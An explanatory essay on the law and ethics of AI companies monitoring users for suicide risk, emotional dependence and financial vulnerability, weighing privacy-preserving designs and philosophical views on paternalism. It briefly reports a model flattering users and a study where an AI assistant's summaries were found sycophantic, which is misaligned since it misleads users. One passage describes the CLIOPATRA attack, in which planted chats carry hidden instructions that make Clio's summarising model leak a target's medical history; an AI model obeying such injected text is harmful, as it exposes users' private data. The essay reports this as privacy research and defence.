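Britain kept the GDPR's structure after leaving the EU, and its Data Protection Act 2018 contains two exceptions written for protecting people.

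The first allows a company to use health data to protect someone from neglect or from physical, mental or emotional harm. An adult must be "at risk", which means the company has reasonable cause to suspect that she has needs for care and support, is suffering harm or at risk of it, and can't protect herself because of those needs. The company must also have a good reason for not getting her consent, for example that asking would undermine the protection. The processing must also serve a substantial public interest.

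The second covers economic well-being, and British banks are its natural users. It applies to adults who are less able to protect their finances because of an injury, illness or disability. Dana wouldn't qualify just because she has four credit cards, but she might if depression was stopping her from dealing with them.

Both grounds are stronger once a company has a reason to worry about someone. To find that reason, an AI company has to scan the chats of millions of people who aren't at risk, and it can't have reasonable cause to suspect all of them. The company could argue that the first ground allows screening because it extends to protecting a *type* of person as well as a named individual, but a court might well find that the wording doesn't cover checking everyone.

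The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made the first step easier by creating a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including safeguarding children and adults at risk. Since February 2026, a company pursuing one of these interests no longer has to weigh its purpose against the person's own interests. Economic well-being isn't on the list, so a company protecting someone's finances still has to weigh the two. Companies relying on the list must still show that the processing is necessary. If they use health data, they also still need one of the 2018 exceptions, which is the harder requirement to meet for an assistant that detects suicidal users.

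### The EU AI Act looks at faces and voices

The EU's AI Act has special rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as someone's face, voice or way of moving. Guidelines published by the European Commission in February 2025 exclude software that infers emotions from written text but include software that infers them from how a person types. The rules therefore probably don't apply to a model that infers from a user's words that she is desperate, but they do apply if it uses the tremor in her voice or the rhythm of her typing.

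The distinction between biometric data and text makes some sense for cameras, since people can't easily control their faces. It makes much less sense for assistants, because a user who types "I can't keep doing this" may reveal more than one who sighs. The EU AI Act also bans emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons, but the Commission reads the ban as not covering text, so a school could still scan pupils' essays for sadness.

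The ban has applied since February 2025. The duty to tell people they are being exposed to emotion recognition was due to start in August 2026, as were the stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include most other emotion recognition. The EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027, though none of these dates matters much for text.

Another of the Act's bans, in force since February 2025, may matter more. It prohibits AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, if it distorts their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A company could break this rule by using a record of Dana's debts to push her towards a ruinous loan, but not just by keeping the record.

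### May a company keep a dependence score?

Suppose Dana moves to Dublin and the company that makes her AI assistant starts calculating a dependence score for her. The score combines how often she visits, how many visits come after midnight, and how much of what she writes is personal. The company stores her score of 0.8 for a year so that it can suggest breaks, though she never asked for any of this.

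The company would first argue that the score isn't health data, because emotional dependence has no agreed clinical definition. That argument would probably succeed for a bare count of visits. But the company built the score to detect a harmful psychological condition, and may have borrowed from scales based on addiction. Given how broadly the EU's highest court has read the ban, a regulator would probably call the score health data.

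In that case the company needs an exception, and none fits. Dana hasn't given explicit consent, though she is capable of giving it. The health care exception requires a professional with a duty of secrecy or someone under a similar obligation. The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law, and no law seems to authorise companies to score adults' dependence on chatbots. The company would have to delete the score or get her explicit consent.

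If the company persuaded the regulator that the score wasn't health data, it could try to rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis. It would have to explain why it needs a stored score when it could train the assistant to encourage everyone to see their friends, as OpenAI does. It would also have to keep the score accurate, which is difficult when nobody can check what a score of 0.8 means. Dana would have the right to object, and if Dana did, the company would need compelling grounds to continue.

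The answer is probably no, although no court or regulator seems to have decided such a case. The company could instead offer the score to people who want it, or count visits for a short time and show the same reminder to everyone above some number. It also could not easily keep the score secret, because the GDPR requires it to tell Dana what it does with her data and to send her the 0.8 if she asks for a copy.

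## Can users be protected with less watching?

A company that can't justify keeping a dependence score on Dana may still be able to help her. Under the proportionality test, a less intrusive alternative can be the right choice even if it misses some people whom full monitoring would catch, as long as it doesn't miss too many.

### A good reply and no flag

The least intrusive option is for the assistant to respond well and for the company to store no assessment of the user. When Dana writes "I can't keep doing this", the assistant responds with a question about what she meant, and gives her a crisis line if she meant suicide. If a classifier scored her message, the company discards the score. Ash, the mental health chatbot, usually gave crisis resources even when its classifier missed the danger, so a capable model may not need a classifier's flag to respond.

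Without a flag, nobody can send a mistaken alert, and a court has no flag to request. But the company usually still has the chat, so someone could read what Dana wrote even though the company has recorded no conclusions about her. This option also misses trouble that builds up over weeks if the assistant has no memory of earlier chats, and it can't do anything once she closes the window.

A clumsy safety response can also put people off. In *The Agony of Opacity*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) describe interview studies in which people felt shocked and rejected when a chatbot's safety mechanisms cut them off. Some then looked for prompts to get around the block. Pendse and coauthors suggest borrowing "role induction" from psychotherapy. When a chat turns to mental health, the assistant would explain what it can and can't help with and ask what support the user wants. They haven't tested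 this, but it would reduce users' privacy very little.

### Detection on the user's own device

Apple already uses on-device detection to protect children. Software on a child's iPhone can check photos in messages for nudity, blur any it finds and offer the child help, without sending the photos to Apple. The company had planned to tell parents when a child under 13 viewed such a photo, but dropped the plan before the 2021 launch after critics warned that some parents are abusive.

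A small classifier on Dana's phone could check her messages and show her a helpline without sending the company the result. The company would still receive the messages, because the assistant runs on its servers. Running the whole assistant on the phone would keep the messages there, but the model would be weaker. On-device detection also misses whatever Dana types on her laptop, and the company can't easily find out how often the detection is wrong.

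The company could also change the software later so that it reports what it finds. Security researchers raised this objection when Apple proposed to check iPhone photos for child abuse images before they reached its servers. They feared that governments would demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

Users don't seem to be asking for local processing. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, only 4% of people shown this option had ever used it for emotional conversations, while 46% of those shown the option to delete a conversation had used it.

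### A summary that only the user sees

Dana's phone could also count how often she opens the assistant late at night and show her the total each week, without analyzing her messages. The totals would track frequency and growth, which were more closely linked to self-declared dependence than session length was. In the Norwegian gambling trial, even a letter telling customers how much they had lost led them to gamble somewhat less, which gives some reason to think such feedback can work.

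A summary doesn't show whether the late nights are doing any harm, but Dana may know. She may also ignore the summary, and someone who already knows she has a problem learns nothing from it. Some people would dislike it. In the survey on privacy controls, 50 participants liked anonymous chats partly because they wouldn't have to come across their old feelings again, and one worried about building up a "cringe archive". Showing only the number of late nights, and letting users turn the count off, would avoid most of this. The phone should also delete old counts, since a partner who can unlock it could read them.

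### Sealed chats

In May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode of its AI assistant. Meta says that nobody but the user, including Meta itself, can read conversations in this mode. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) points out that in ordinary incognito modes, the company providing the assistant can still see the questions and answers.

*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains how it works. The user's phone first checks a cryptographic certificate showing that the server is running software that Meta has publicly logged and outside auditors have reviewed. The phone then encrypts the message and sends it through a relay run by another company, Fastly. Fastly can identify the user but can't read the message, and Meta's gateway receives the message without the sender's identity. Only a sealed part of the server's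 hardware can decrypt the message. The model writes its reply there, and the system wipes the data afterward.

Users still have to trust the chipmaker, the software and the relay. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in the system, and Meta fixed the eight serious ones before launch. Researchers have also found ways to break into similar hardware, but doing so is much harder than opening a chat log. The idea is spreading. Confer, a chatbot from the founder of the messaging app Signal, encrypts conversations with a key stored on the user's device, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation.

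Sealing a chat doesn't stop the assistant from responding to a crisis. According to Good Morning America, Incognito Chat has safety features that prevent it from answering questions about harmful topics. Sealing does prevent human review unless the user reports a message. A sealed system could in principle alert a contact the user had chosen, and outsiders could inspect the software to confirm that it shared nothing else. But nobody would remove the false alarms first, and in the earlier worked example most flags were wrong before human review.

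Incognito Chat also keeps no record of a conversation after the user leaves it, so it couldn't detect Dana's pattern of late nights. The lack of a transcript protects her from subpoenas, but it also protects Meta from families who want to know what its assistant said. Christakis and Swire summarise the legal consequence as "no knowledge, no liability".

### Studying everyone and identifying no one

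Companies can also look for dependence among their users as a whole. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool that Anthropic uses for this kind of study, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. If one of Dana's chats were in the sample, it would go through these steps:

1. **Summarise.** Claude answers a researcher's question about the chat, such as what the user wants, and leaves out identifying details. The answer might be "reassurance about debt".
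2. **Cluster.** Software groups the answers by similarity of meaning.
3. **Suppress small groups.** The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Describe.** Claude writes a title and short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. **Audit.** A model reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

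Clio shows researchers only the topic groups and their sizes. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented chats, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Analyzing 100,000 chats cost about $49, so a company can't justify skipping this kind of analysis because of the cost.

Sharma and colleagues used Clio to look for trends as well as count vulnerable users. In conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, they found a rise in patterns such as users letting Claude make personal decisions, and in conditions that go with them, such as attachment and reliance. They don't know why. Claude may have changed, or different people may have started giving feedback. Users also gave the worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that watched only satisfaction scores would have missed the problem.

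A trend like this is based on conversations, so it can give a misleading picture of people. Suppose 1% of users are dependent and have 30 conversations a month each, while everyone else has three. The dependent users then account for about 9% of conversations. If they doubled their use, their share would rise to about 17%, even though no one else had become dependent.

Clio can't help Dana herself, because the steps that protect her privacy also prevent anyone from finding her. Her account isn't attached to the results, and if her situation is unusual, the system discards it. Sharma's team also analysed one transcript at a time, so they couldn't distinguish one woman chatting on 20 nights from 20 women chatting on one night each. Clio can, however, show Anthropic where to improve the model for everyone. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of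 a million chats sought personal guidance, and identified the topics on which Claude flattered people too much.

When Anthropic uses the tool to look for people breaking its rules, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the audit that otherwise protect users, and a small number of authorised staff can link results to accounts. Searching for dependent users in the same way would be ordinary monitoring of individuals.

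Even the research version of Clio can leak private information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attack on a copy of Clio using invented medical chats. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker plants 49 chats that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions to reveal what the remaining chat says. The target's chat brings the group to 50, so Clio doesn't discard it. An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract their medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the extracted history was almost always correct.

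Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) argues that such an attack is impractical on the real system, partly because each study uses a random sample from a period that Anthropic reveals only afterwards. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published results and failed. Annamalai and coauthors reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that attackers can plant huge numbers of chats. Sampling is still a strong defence, because if a study includes one chat in 100, there is a 99% chance that a particular chat of Dana's isn't in it. But a minimum group size can't guarantee anonymity by itself. Some newer systems offer a mathematical limit on how much any one chat can reveal, which would be safer for a subject like this.

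The results also need careful reading. Anthropic warns that Clio's summaries sometimes "assume the worst", and that a question which presumes a problem will lead Clio to report one in every chat. Asking "How is this user dependent on Claude?" would make every user look dependent. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

### Deciding in advance

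People who know their own warning signs can say beforehand what they want to happen. For suicide risk, Trusted Contact lets a user choose whom OpenAI may alert. For habits, a self-set limit works. Dana could ask the assistant to stop at one in the morning and to make her wait a day before she can change the rule.

Mental health care has a fuller version, the advance directive, in which a patient records while well how she wants to be treated in a crisis. Pendse and colleagues propose an opt-in equivalent for chatbots. Users would describe the behaviour that suggests they are getting worse, the help they would accept and the people close to them. Dana might write, "If I'm here after two for a third night running, ask if I've slept and tell me to ring my sister." The company wouldn't have to guess what is normal for her, but the system would need a list of her weak points, which should be stored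 on her phone if possible.

The evidence from psychiatry is mixed. In a French trial by Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022), 27% of patients who got help from a peer worker in writing a directive were compulsorily admitted to hospital within a year, compared with 40% of the others. An English trial of similar plans by Graham Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) found almost no difference, 18% against 20%. In both trials the plans were meant for clinicians, who could do far more for a patient than a chatbot can for Dana.

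### The people who don't sign up

Voluntary schemes may miss the people who most need them. The best comparison is gambling self-exclusion, in which gamblers ask firms to refuse their bets. Estimates of the share of problem gamblers who enrolled in Canadian schemes range from under 1% to 7%. In 2010 Australia's Productivity Commission put the share there at between 10% and 20%.

Britain's GAMSTOP does better, probably because one online form covers every licensed gambling site. More than half a million people have registered since 2018. A 2023 survey for the Gambling Commission put 2.5% of adults, about 1.3 million people, in the highest-risk group. Even if everyone who registered were in that group and still barred from gambling sites, most of the group would be outside the scheme.

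Low enrolment greatly reduces the share of at-risk users that alerts can help. If only 10% of users at risk had named a contact, the company in the earlier worked example would send correct alerts for about 8% of all users at risk instead of 81%.

Help with the form can greatly increase enrolment. Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues (2006) surveyed psychiatric outpatients in five American cities and found that between 4% and 13% had an advance directive, though at least two-thirds in every city said they would want one if somebody helped them. In a separate trial, 61% of patients offered a session with a trained helper completed a directive, compared with 3% of the others. A settings page that NPR's reporters had trouble finding gives users much less help than a trained helper would.

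Getting more people to use a protective tool doesn't necessarily help them. Ekaterina Ivanova and colleagues (2019) prompted a random selection of new customers of an online gambling site in Finland to set a deposit limit. Those customers were more likely to set one, but they lost about as much money as customers who got no prompt.

The objection is therefore strong against relying only on nominated contacts and self-set limits. It is much weaker against a good reply, which users don't have to sign up for, or a private usage summary, which a company could reasonably turn on for everyone because only the user sees it.

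### Controls on the monitoring that remains

Some monitoring will continue, if only because the law requires companies to detect suicidal users. Six controls would each prevent or limit a kind of failure that has already happened or could easily happen.

| Control | What the company does | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Deletes flags after days or weeks | An old flag turning up in a custody dispute |
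| Separation | Keeps flags away from advertising and model training | Crisis Text Line sharing data with a customer service company |
| Minimal disclosure | Tells the recipient only what they need in order to help | Vancouver's unprotected screenshots of pupils' writing |
| Notice | Explains what triggers review, and warns the user before an alert | The Durham teacher who promised confidentiality while software was scanning |
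| Appeal | Gives someone the power to hear the user and correct the record | Google's refusal to restore a cleared father's account |
| Published error rates | Has clinicians check a random sample | Lawrence schools receiving mostly false alarms |

Limits on retention matter most, because the other controls can fail later. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), Christakis similarly argues that breach notification laws don't address how much sensitive data a company had kept. A judge can override a deletion schedule, as happened with OpenAI's, but can't recover flags that have already been deleted.

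Deleting data quickly makes appeals harder, as the photography students in Lawrence found when Gaggle deleted the pictures that could have cleared them. A company could give the user a copy of the flag and the reason for it before deleting the original. Measuring error rates also requires someone to read chats, so the company should ask for volunteers or keep the sample small. Volunteers may differ from other users, but an imperfect estimate of the error rate would be much better than none.

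Keeping safety data separate from a company's other uses works best when the limit is technical and doesn't depend on a promise. If a flag is encrypted and only the safety team holds the key, a marketing manager can't use it even if the company's policy changes.

### Four ways to notice Dana's nights

Suppose a million adults use an assistant, and 10,000 of them use it at night in a way that is becoming harmful. A company could try to notice this in four ways:

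- **Reply only.** The assistant responds to what the user says that night. Suppose 30% of the 10,000 say something that a good model would pick up.
- **Private count.** The user's phone counts late nights and shows her the total. Suppose this picks out 60% of the 10,000, and 4% of everyone else.
- **Advance rule.** The user asks the assistant to message someone if the count gets too high. Suppose 10% of the 10,000 set this up.
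- **Company score.** The company analyses six months of chats, and staff review the flagged accounts. Suppose the score picks out 80% of the 10,000, and 2% of everyone else.

All of these rates are invented, but they allow a comparison.

| Design | What it stores | Who learns of it | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Nothing beyond the chat | The user | 7,000 |
| Private count | A number on her phone | The user | 4,000 |
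| Advance rule | The rule, the count and a contact's details | The user and her contact | 9,400 |
| Company score | Six months of chats, a score and a flag | Company staff, and perhaps a court | 2,000 |

The private count makes the most mistakes. It flags 39,600 people who are fine, such as night-shift workers and parents of new babies, but they know why they are awake and can dismiss the message in a second. The company score wrongly flags 19,800 people, but staff must read their private conversations to find out that they are fine.

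A company could also combine the first two designs. If what people say is unrelated to how often they appear at night, the combination misses 2,800 people, and the company score would find only 800 more than the combination does. If everyone who says something also shows up in the count, the combination misses 4,000, and the score would find 2,000 more. Either way, staff would have to open 27,800 people's histories to find them.

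The combination would probably work well for Dana. She has told the assistant that she hasn't slept properly in weeks, and her phone would show that she was up using it most nights in September. She might still ignore both, and a message to her sister might do more good than a number on a screen. So the advance rule is worth offering too, even though few people would use it.

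## When is it right to watch people for their own good?

If Dana's phone shows her how many nights she has spent with the assistant, she decides what to do about them, but a company that keeps its own count and messages her sister without being asked has made part of that decision for her. Philosophers were debating when anyone may make such decisions for an adult long before chatbots existed.

### The man on the bridge

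John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), allowed society to coerce people only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good, he wrote, "is not a sufficient warrant". The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments behind this. The first is that people know their own circumstances far better than anyone else does, so outsiders who interfere will usually get it wrong. Dana knows whether she meant the loans, and the company can only guess. This argument fails when there is evidence that the outsider knows better. The second is that making your own choices is part of being a person, so overruling an adult for her own good wrongs her even if she ends up better off.

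Mill would nevertheless let an officer grab a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge, if there is no time to warn him. The man doesn't want to fall into the river, so stopping him respects what he wants. Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, built a general rule on this example. A choice is fully voluntary if the person knows the relevant facts and nothing is forcing her or clouding her judgement. Soft paternalism permits interference only when a dangerous choice falls well short of this standard, or briefly, to find out whether it does. Once the officer has told the man that the bridge is unsafe, he must let him cross if he still wants to, though a hard paternalist would sometimes still stop him.

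Choices can be more or less voluntary. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg requires a choice to be more voluntary as the harm gets larger and harder to reverse. The standard for staying up until four is very low, but for a wish to die it is so high that Feinberg presumes the wish isn't voluntary until someone shows otherwise.

Feinberg refuses to weigh anything beyond that point. As Malm (2005) summarises him, it doesn't matter how big the harm is or how little coercion would prevent it, because "sovereignty is an all or nothing concept". Arneson calls this kind of absolutism fanaticism, because the good at stake can be enormous and the interference slight. The proportionality test weighs the good against the interference, so it fits Arneson's view better than Feinberg's. Someone who agrees with Feinberg has to ask first whether the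 choice was really Dana's, and stop there if it was.

Dworkin's position is between theirs. He asks what protection rational people would agree to in advance, knowing that they are sometimes weak, confused or ignorant, and he compares it to buying insurance. He thinks they would accept some interference with three sorts of decision:

1. decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible
2. decisions made under extreme psychological or social pressure
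3. decisions involving dangers that people don't understand or appreciate

For suicide he suggests an enforced waiting period, and he sees no reason why people would agree to an absolute ban. He also requires the authorities to prove, to a high standard, how serious and how likely the harm is: "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". They must also use the least restrictive method that works, even if it costs much more, so an AI company couldn't justify keeping everyone's history by saying that private counts are expensive to build.

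These philosophers were mostly thinking about laws, and monitoring may not count as paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, also by Dworkin, defines it as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, only because this is supposed to benefit her. A helpline banner hardly qualifies, since Dana can ignore it. A message to her sister does qualify if Dana never agreed to it, because it takes away her decision about who knows. Secret scoring is harder to classify because it doesn't stop Dana from doing anything. But the encyclopedia counts withholding information that someone has a right to as interference, and Dana arguably has a right to know about the score.

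### Finding one person by watching everyone

The officer can see the man walking towards the bridge, but an AI company can find the people in danger only by analysing everyone else's chats too. Soft paternalism can justify stepping in when Dana isn't thinking clearly, because the choice isn't really hers, but it doesn't justify analysing the chats of users whose judgement is fine in order to find her.

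Feinberg noticed a similar problem with laws against private immorality. The authorities would have to look into locked rooms to enforce them, and he thought the laws were not nearly worth this "massive forfeiture of privacy." His conclusion doesn't directly apply here, because preventing suicide is worth much more than preventing harmless sex. But in both cases, people with nothing to hide lose privacy.

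In the earlier worked example, for every million users, the company sent 1,215 correct alerts after its reviewers opened the chats of almost 10,000 people who weren't at risk. If one correct alert in 100 prevents a serious harm, software scans about 82,000 people for each harm prevented, and reviewers read the private conversations of about 820 people who were fine. Many people would accept the scanning on those terms, but the reading is harder to accept. If only one correct alert in 1,000 prevents a serious harm, both numbers are ten times higher.

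The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* describes two ways of judging surveillance. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can defend watching everyone in a shopping centre if that catches enough thieves. A deontologist, who thinks people have rights that good results don't override, asks what each person has done that justifies watching her, and most users of an app have done nothing of that kind.

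The best reply to the deontologist is that monitoring can work like insurance. Nobody knows in advance who will have a terrible year, so everyone might agree to a little scanning in return for help if they need it. A lifeguard watches every swimmer to find the one who is drowning, and strong swimmers don't feel insulted. But they can see him, he sees only how they swim, and he forgets them by evening. A classifier that checks the current message, shows a helpline and discards the score is quite like a lifeguard. The comparison fails once the company keeps six months of history for reviewers to read.

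### Why a company might have to look

Some people think a company has a duty to monitor, not just permission. In a 1972 essay, Peter Singer argued that anyone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning must wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a child's life. Showing Dana a crisis line likewise costs a company almost nothing. Even Mill thought society could compel people to save a life, and *On Liberty* denies that leaving adults free means "selfish indifference" to their welfare.

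However, a duty to rescue a child you can see doesn't obviously include a duty to check ponds for drowning children. Supporters can answer that the company's model has already processed Dana's words to write a reply, so ignoring them makes the company more like a passer-by who looks away. That argument is persuasive for the message in front of the assistant, but much less so for patterns that appear only after the company has combined months of chats to look for them. Singer's rescuer also ruins his own clothes, whereas much of the burden of monitoring falls on other users.

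A company has a stronger duty to protect users from harm that it helped to cause. Someone who digs a pond beside a playground has to do more to keep children safe from it than a passer-by does. If an assistant makes people dependent, and the company earns more as a result, it can't treat their dependence as a private matter that it happened to notice. Researchers haven't settled how often this happens, but the company is better placed than anyone to find out, and it shouldn't benefit from failing to investigate.

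This responsibility doesn't automatically justify monitoring individuals. A manufacturer whose ladders collapse should fix the ladders before monitoring how customers use them, and an AI company can likewise change how its model responds to everyone. Individual monitoring becomes easier to defend if those changes fail, or if people the product has already harmed need help they won't otherwise get.

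Users may also rely on someone noticing. The pupil near Seattle who wrote messages for her school's software to find was asking for help in the only way that felt safe to her. When a company invites people to name a trusted contact, it makes something close to a promise, and quietly letting the system lapse would wrong them. But many other users rely on nobody reading their chats, and the company can respect both groups' expectations only if it tells everyone clearly what it does.

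### Care and control

The sociologist David Lyon thinks monitoring can be both care, as its supporters tend to describe it, and control, as its critics call it. His *Surveillance* (2022) defines surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" that may aim to influence, manage, protect or direct people. The word comes from the French for "watch over", which can describe what parents do with small children or what guards do with prisoners.

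Lyon (2010) argues in *Surveillance, Power and Everyday Life* that power is always part of the relationship, because the organisation sorts people into categories and treats them accordingly. Once the company has put Dana in a category such as "dependent", it may give her different replies or fewer features. Even if it does this out of concern for her, she can't choose the category and may not know it exists.

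A company's good intentions don't settle whether its monitoring is acceptable. Real Life's *The Weaponization of Care* argues that technology companies use the language of care precisely when they want people to get used to more intimate surveillance. James Harding has objected to Lyon that the idea of caring surveillance can excuse abusive systems by suggesting that they should be reformed rather than abolished. Lyon replies that abuses should end, but that caring surveillance is still possible and worth aiming for. Lyon's view fits the evidence better, since the calls to Norwegian gamblers seem to have helped them. But those calls involved little control, because the callers told customers a fact about themselves and left the decision to them.

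### Why a company might have to look away

Monitoring can be disrespectful even if it never makes a mistake. A company that scores every adult for signs of impaired judgement treats them all as people who may be unable to run their own lives. Feinberg warns that if we treat adults as children, they "will come in time to be like children". This objection is weaker when the company asks openly. Doctors routinely ask patients about their mood, and few patients mind, because they can see the question and decline to answer it, whereas people who are scored secretly can do neither.

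Monitoring can also make it harder for people to think aloud in private. People often write things to find out whether they believe them, and Dana may type "I can't keep doing this" partly to see how it looks. The *Surveillance Ethics* entry describes Thomas Scanlon's view that people need zones in which they don't have to be alert to observers. If Dana knows that a reviewer may read her words, she may still write them, but she will write with that reader in mind. This should worry soft paternalists in particular, because they want people's choices to be calm, informed and their own, and private space to think helps people make such choices.

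The third objection is about power. Feinberg thinks anyone who stops a person for her own good must let her challenge the decision before an official tribunal, with stricter procedures when the presumption against her is stronger. The tribunal's job would be "to determine whether the choice really is his", not whether it was wise. No AI company seems to offer anything like this to a user it has flagged. The company sets the threshold for flagging, keeps the record, judges any complaint and makes money from the user's attention. Dworkin wanted strict limits on paternalistic laws because lawmakers can be ignorant, malicious or stupid. Voters can at least remove lawmakers, but users can't remove the people who run an AI company.

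### Whether consent settles it

If Dana had agreed to all this, most of these objections would lose their force. *Surveillance Ethics* gives the example of supermarket loyalty cards. Customers let the shop track their purchases in return for discounts, but would object if it also tracked people who had refused a card.

Clicking "I agree" is much weaker evidence of agreement than taking a loyalty card, because many users never read the terms. A click may be enough in law, but by Feinberg's standard a choice isn't fully voluntary if the person doesn't know what she is choosing. So a company would be inconsistent if it overrode Dana's wishes at three in the morning because she wasn't thinking clearly, then defended this with a click she made without reading the terms. For her agreement to count morally, she should agree to a short, specific description of the monitoring, and she should be able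 to refuse the monitoring and still use the assistant.

Dworkin's insurance argument doesn't by itself justify an AI company in monitoring users for their own good. It shows at most that rational people *would* agree to some protection. It also relies on their agreeing to a government with elected representatives, and an AI company is not such a government.

Agreement that someone gives while she is well can outweigh objections she makes in a crisis. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens and told them to ignore any later order to release him. The crew may refuse to release him because he was guarding against this change of mind. Similarly, if Dana names her sister as the person to alert in June and asks the company to ignore objections she makes in a crisis, the company has a good reason to alert her sister in September even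 if Dana begs it not to.

But Odysseus's crew knew he was hearing the Sirens, while a company has only a classifier and a reviewer's impression. Dana may be calm and have fallen out with her sister in August. Her June decision should bind her only if there is good evidence that she is in the state she had in mind, and it should lapse unless she renews it. She should also be able to remove her sister at once, unless she asked for a delay herself. A compulsory delay would protect some people from a bad impulse, but it would stop others from quickly removing a contact who had become abusive.

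Dependence makes consent to monitoring harder to judge. Someone who can't get through the day without an assistant will accept almost any terms to keep it, so her agreement means little. Her refusal may not be free either, because she may be protecting the habit. The company can't solve this by accepting whichever answer it prefers. The fairest approach is to ask new users before they become dependent, give them access whatever they answer, and respect a later refusal unless there is evidence of serious danger, since most people who rely heavily on something can still make decisions about it.

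### A stated intention to die tonight

Suppose an adult tells an assistant that she intends to kill herself tonight. Few aims matter more than preventing her death, and a classifier can often recognise such a statement from a single message. The assistant should first ask about immediate danger and give her a crisis line. If she has chosen a contact, a reviewer should read enough of the conversation to decide whether to alert that person. Feinberg and Dworkin would both support this much. Feinberg accepts that a wish to die may sometimes be voluntary, but nobody could establish that from one night's chat.

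Calling emergency services without her agreement is a closer decision. It is probably justified if a trained reviewer believes she is in immediate danger, she won't or can't seek help, and nobody she has chosen can reach her. The reason is the size and permanence of the harm, since there is little evidence about the effects of uninvited visits. If good data showed that these visits led to more deaths or serious injuries than they prevented, calling would be wrong even if the flag was accurate. The case for calling would be stronger if a trained crisis team would come instead of armed police. Someone who requires proof of benefit before any intrusion could reasonably stop at the crisis line and her chosen contact.

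### Months of growing dependence

Suppose that over six months a user has come to spend most of her nights talking to an assistant and has stopped seeing friends. Helping her is worthwhile, but it isn't clear that a dependence score would help, because researchers can't yet distinguish harmful reliance from heavy use that does someone good. There is also time to try something gentler, since one more night would do very little irreversible harm.

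Dworkin describes three kinds of smoker. One doesn't know the risks, another knows them and wants to stop but can't, and a third knows them but doesn't give them enough weight. Similarly, a user who hasn't noticed how much time she spends with the assistant needs information, which a private count provides. If she wants to cut down and can't, she needs a limit she sets herself. The company would have to impose its own view of her good only if she knows and doesn't mind, and in that case she may be right that the assistant is better than the companionship she had before.

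A company score therefore fails the test at present, mainly because less intrusive measures are available and nobody has shown that the score would help. It could pass if researchers validated a measure of harm, showed in a randomised trial that contacting people improved their lives, and found evidence that private counts and better replies had failed. Proof that the assistant caused the dependence would strengthen the company's duty to act, but the company should change the assistant first.

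### Spending that suggests a gambling problem

Suppose a man's deposits with a gambling firm have tripled in two months. The firm has to record deposits anyway, so checking them for changes intrudes little further on his privacy. A phone call might well help him, and the firm profits from his losses. It is justified in monitoring his deposits and calling him, and probably has a duty to do so.

Checking a customer's credit record is harder to defend, because nobody has yet shown that it reduces harm. The case for it would be stronger if a trial showed that it did, and much weaker if there were evidence that flagged customers moved to illegal sites or that firms used clean results to choose whom to market to.

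If the man says he understands the odds and wants to carry on, Feinberg and Arneson would probably disagree about what should happen next. Feinberg lists five factors that make a risk reasonable or unreasonable, including how much the goal is worth to the person, which he thinks outsiders struggle to judge. He would accept a mandatory deposit limit only if compulsion or ignorance were driving the gambling. Arneson could accept a modest limit even on a voluntary gambler if it would save him from ruin. It would therefore matter a great deal whether the man had repeatedly tried to stop.

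If he only asked an AI assistant about betting, the assistant could tell him about gambling blocks in its reply. A stored flag would add little, because the company can't see his deposits or limit them. A flag would add more if he let the assistant make his payments, because the assistant would then see much of what his bank sees.

### Children

Mill meant his principle only for adults. Dworkin thinks parents may restrict a child's freedom, and sometimes have a duty to, because children lack some of the capacities needed for good decisions. But he describes this as a wager that the child will later recognise that the parents were right. Arneson points out that, on Feinberg's view, later gratitude isn't enough to justify restricting an adult, because a young adult who freely takes up smoking is making his own choice, even if he will regret it at 60.

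This makes protective monitoring easier to justify for children, but doesn't justify all of it. Children need somewhere to think aloud at least as much as adults do, since they are still working out who they are. Rooney (2012) warns that adults can mistake the fixed, partial picture in surveillance records for the truth about a child. *From the Beginning*, an article on children and surveillance, describes sellers who tell parents that they can't trust their children and must spy on them. Companies selling reassurance to parents have a reason to exaggerate how much monitoring a child needs.

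The answers in the three cases are different for children. If a 14-year-old says she intends to die tonight, the company should normally alert a parent even if she objects, unless the parent is part of the danger. If it can't reach anyone suitable, it should call for help. To prevent dependence, it can set time limits for all children without working out which of them are dependent. A gambling firm shouldn't accept deposits from children, so it should have none to monitor.

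A child's claim to privacy grows with age. A nine-year-old has little claim to keep a crisis from her parents, while a 17-year-old is entitled to almost as much privacy as an adult and should be told in advance what would trigger an alert. Dworkin's wager that the child will later approve also depends on what the alert reveals. A teenager may one day be grateful that her parents learned she was suicidal, but a pupil has no reason to be grateful for an alert that outed him to a hostile family.
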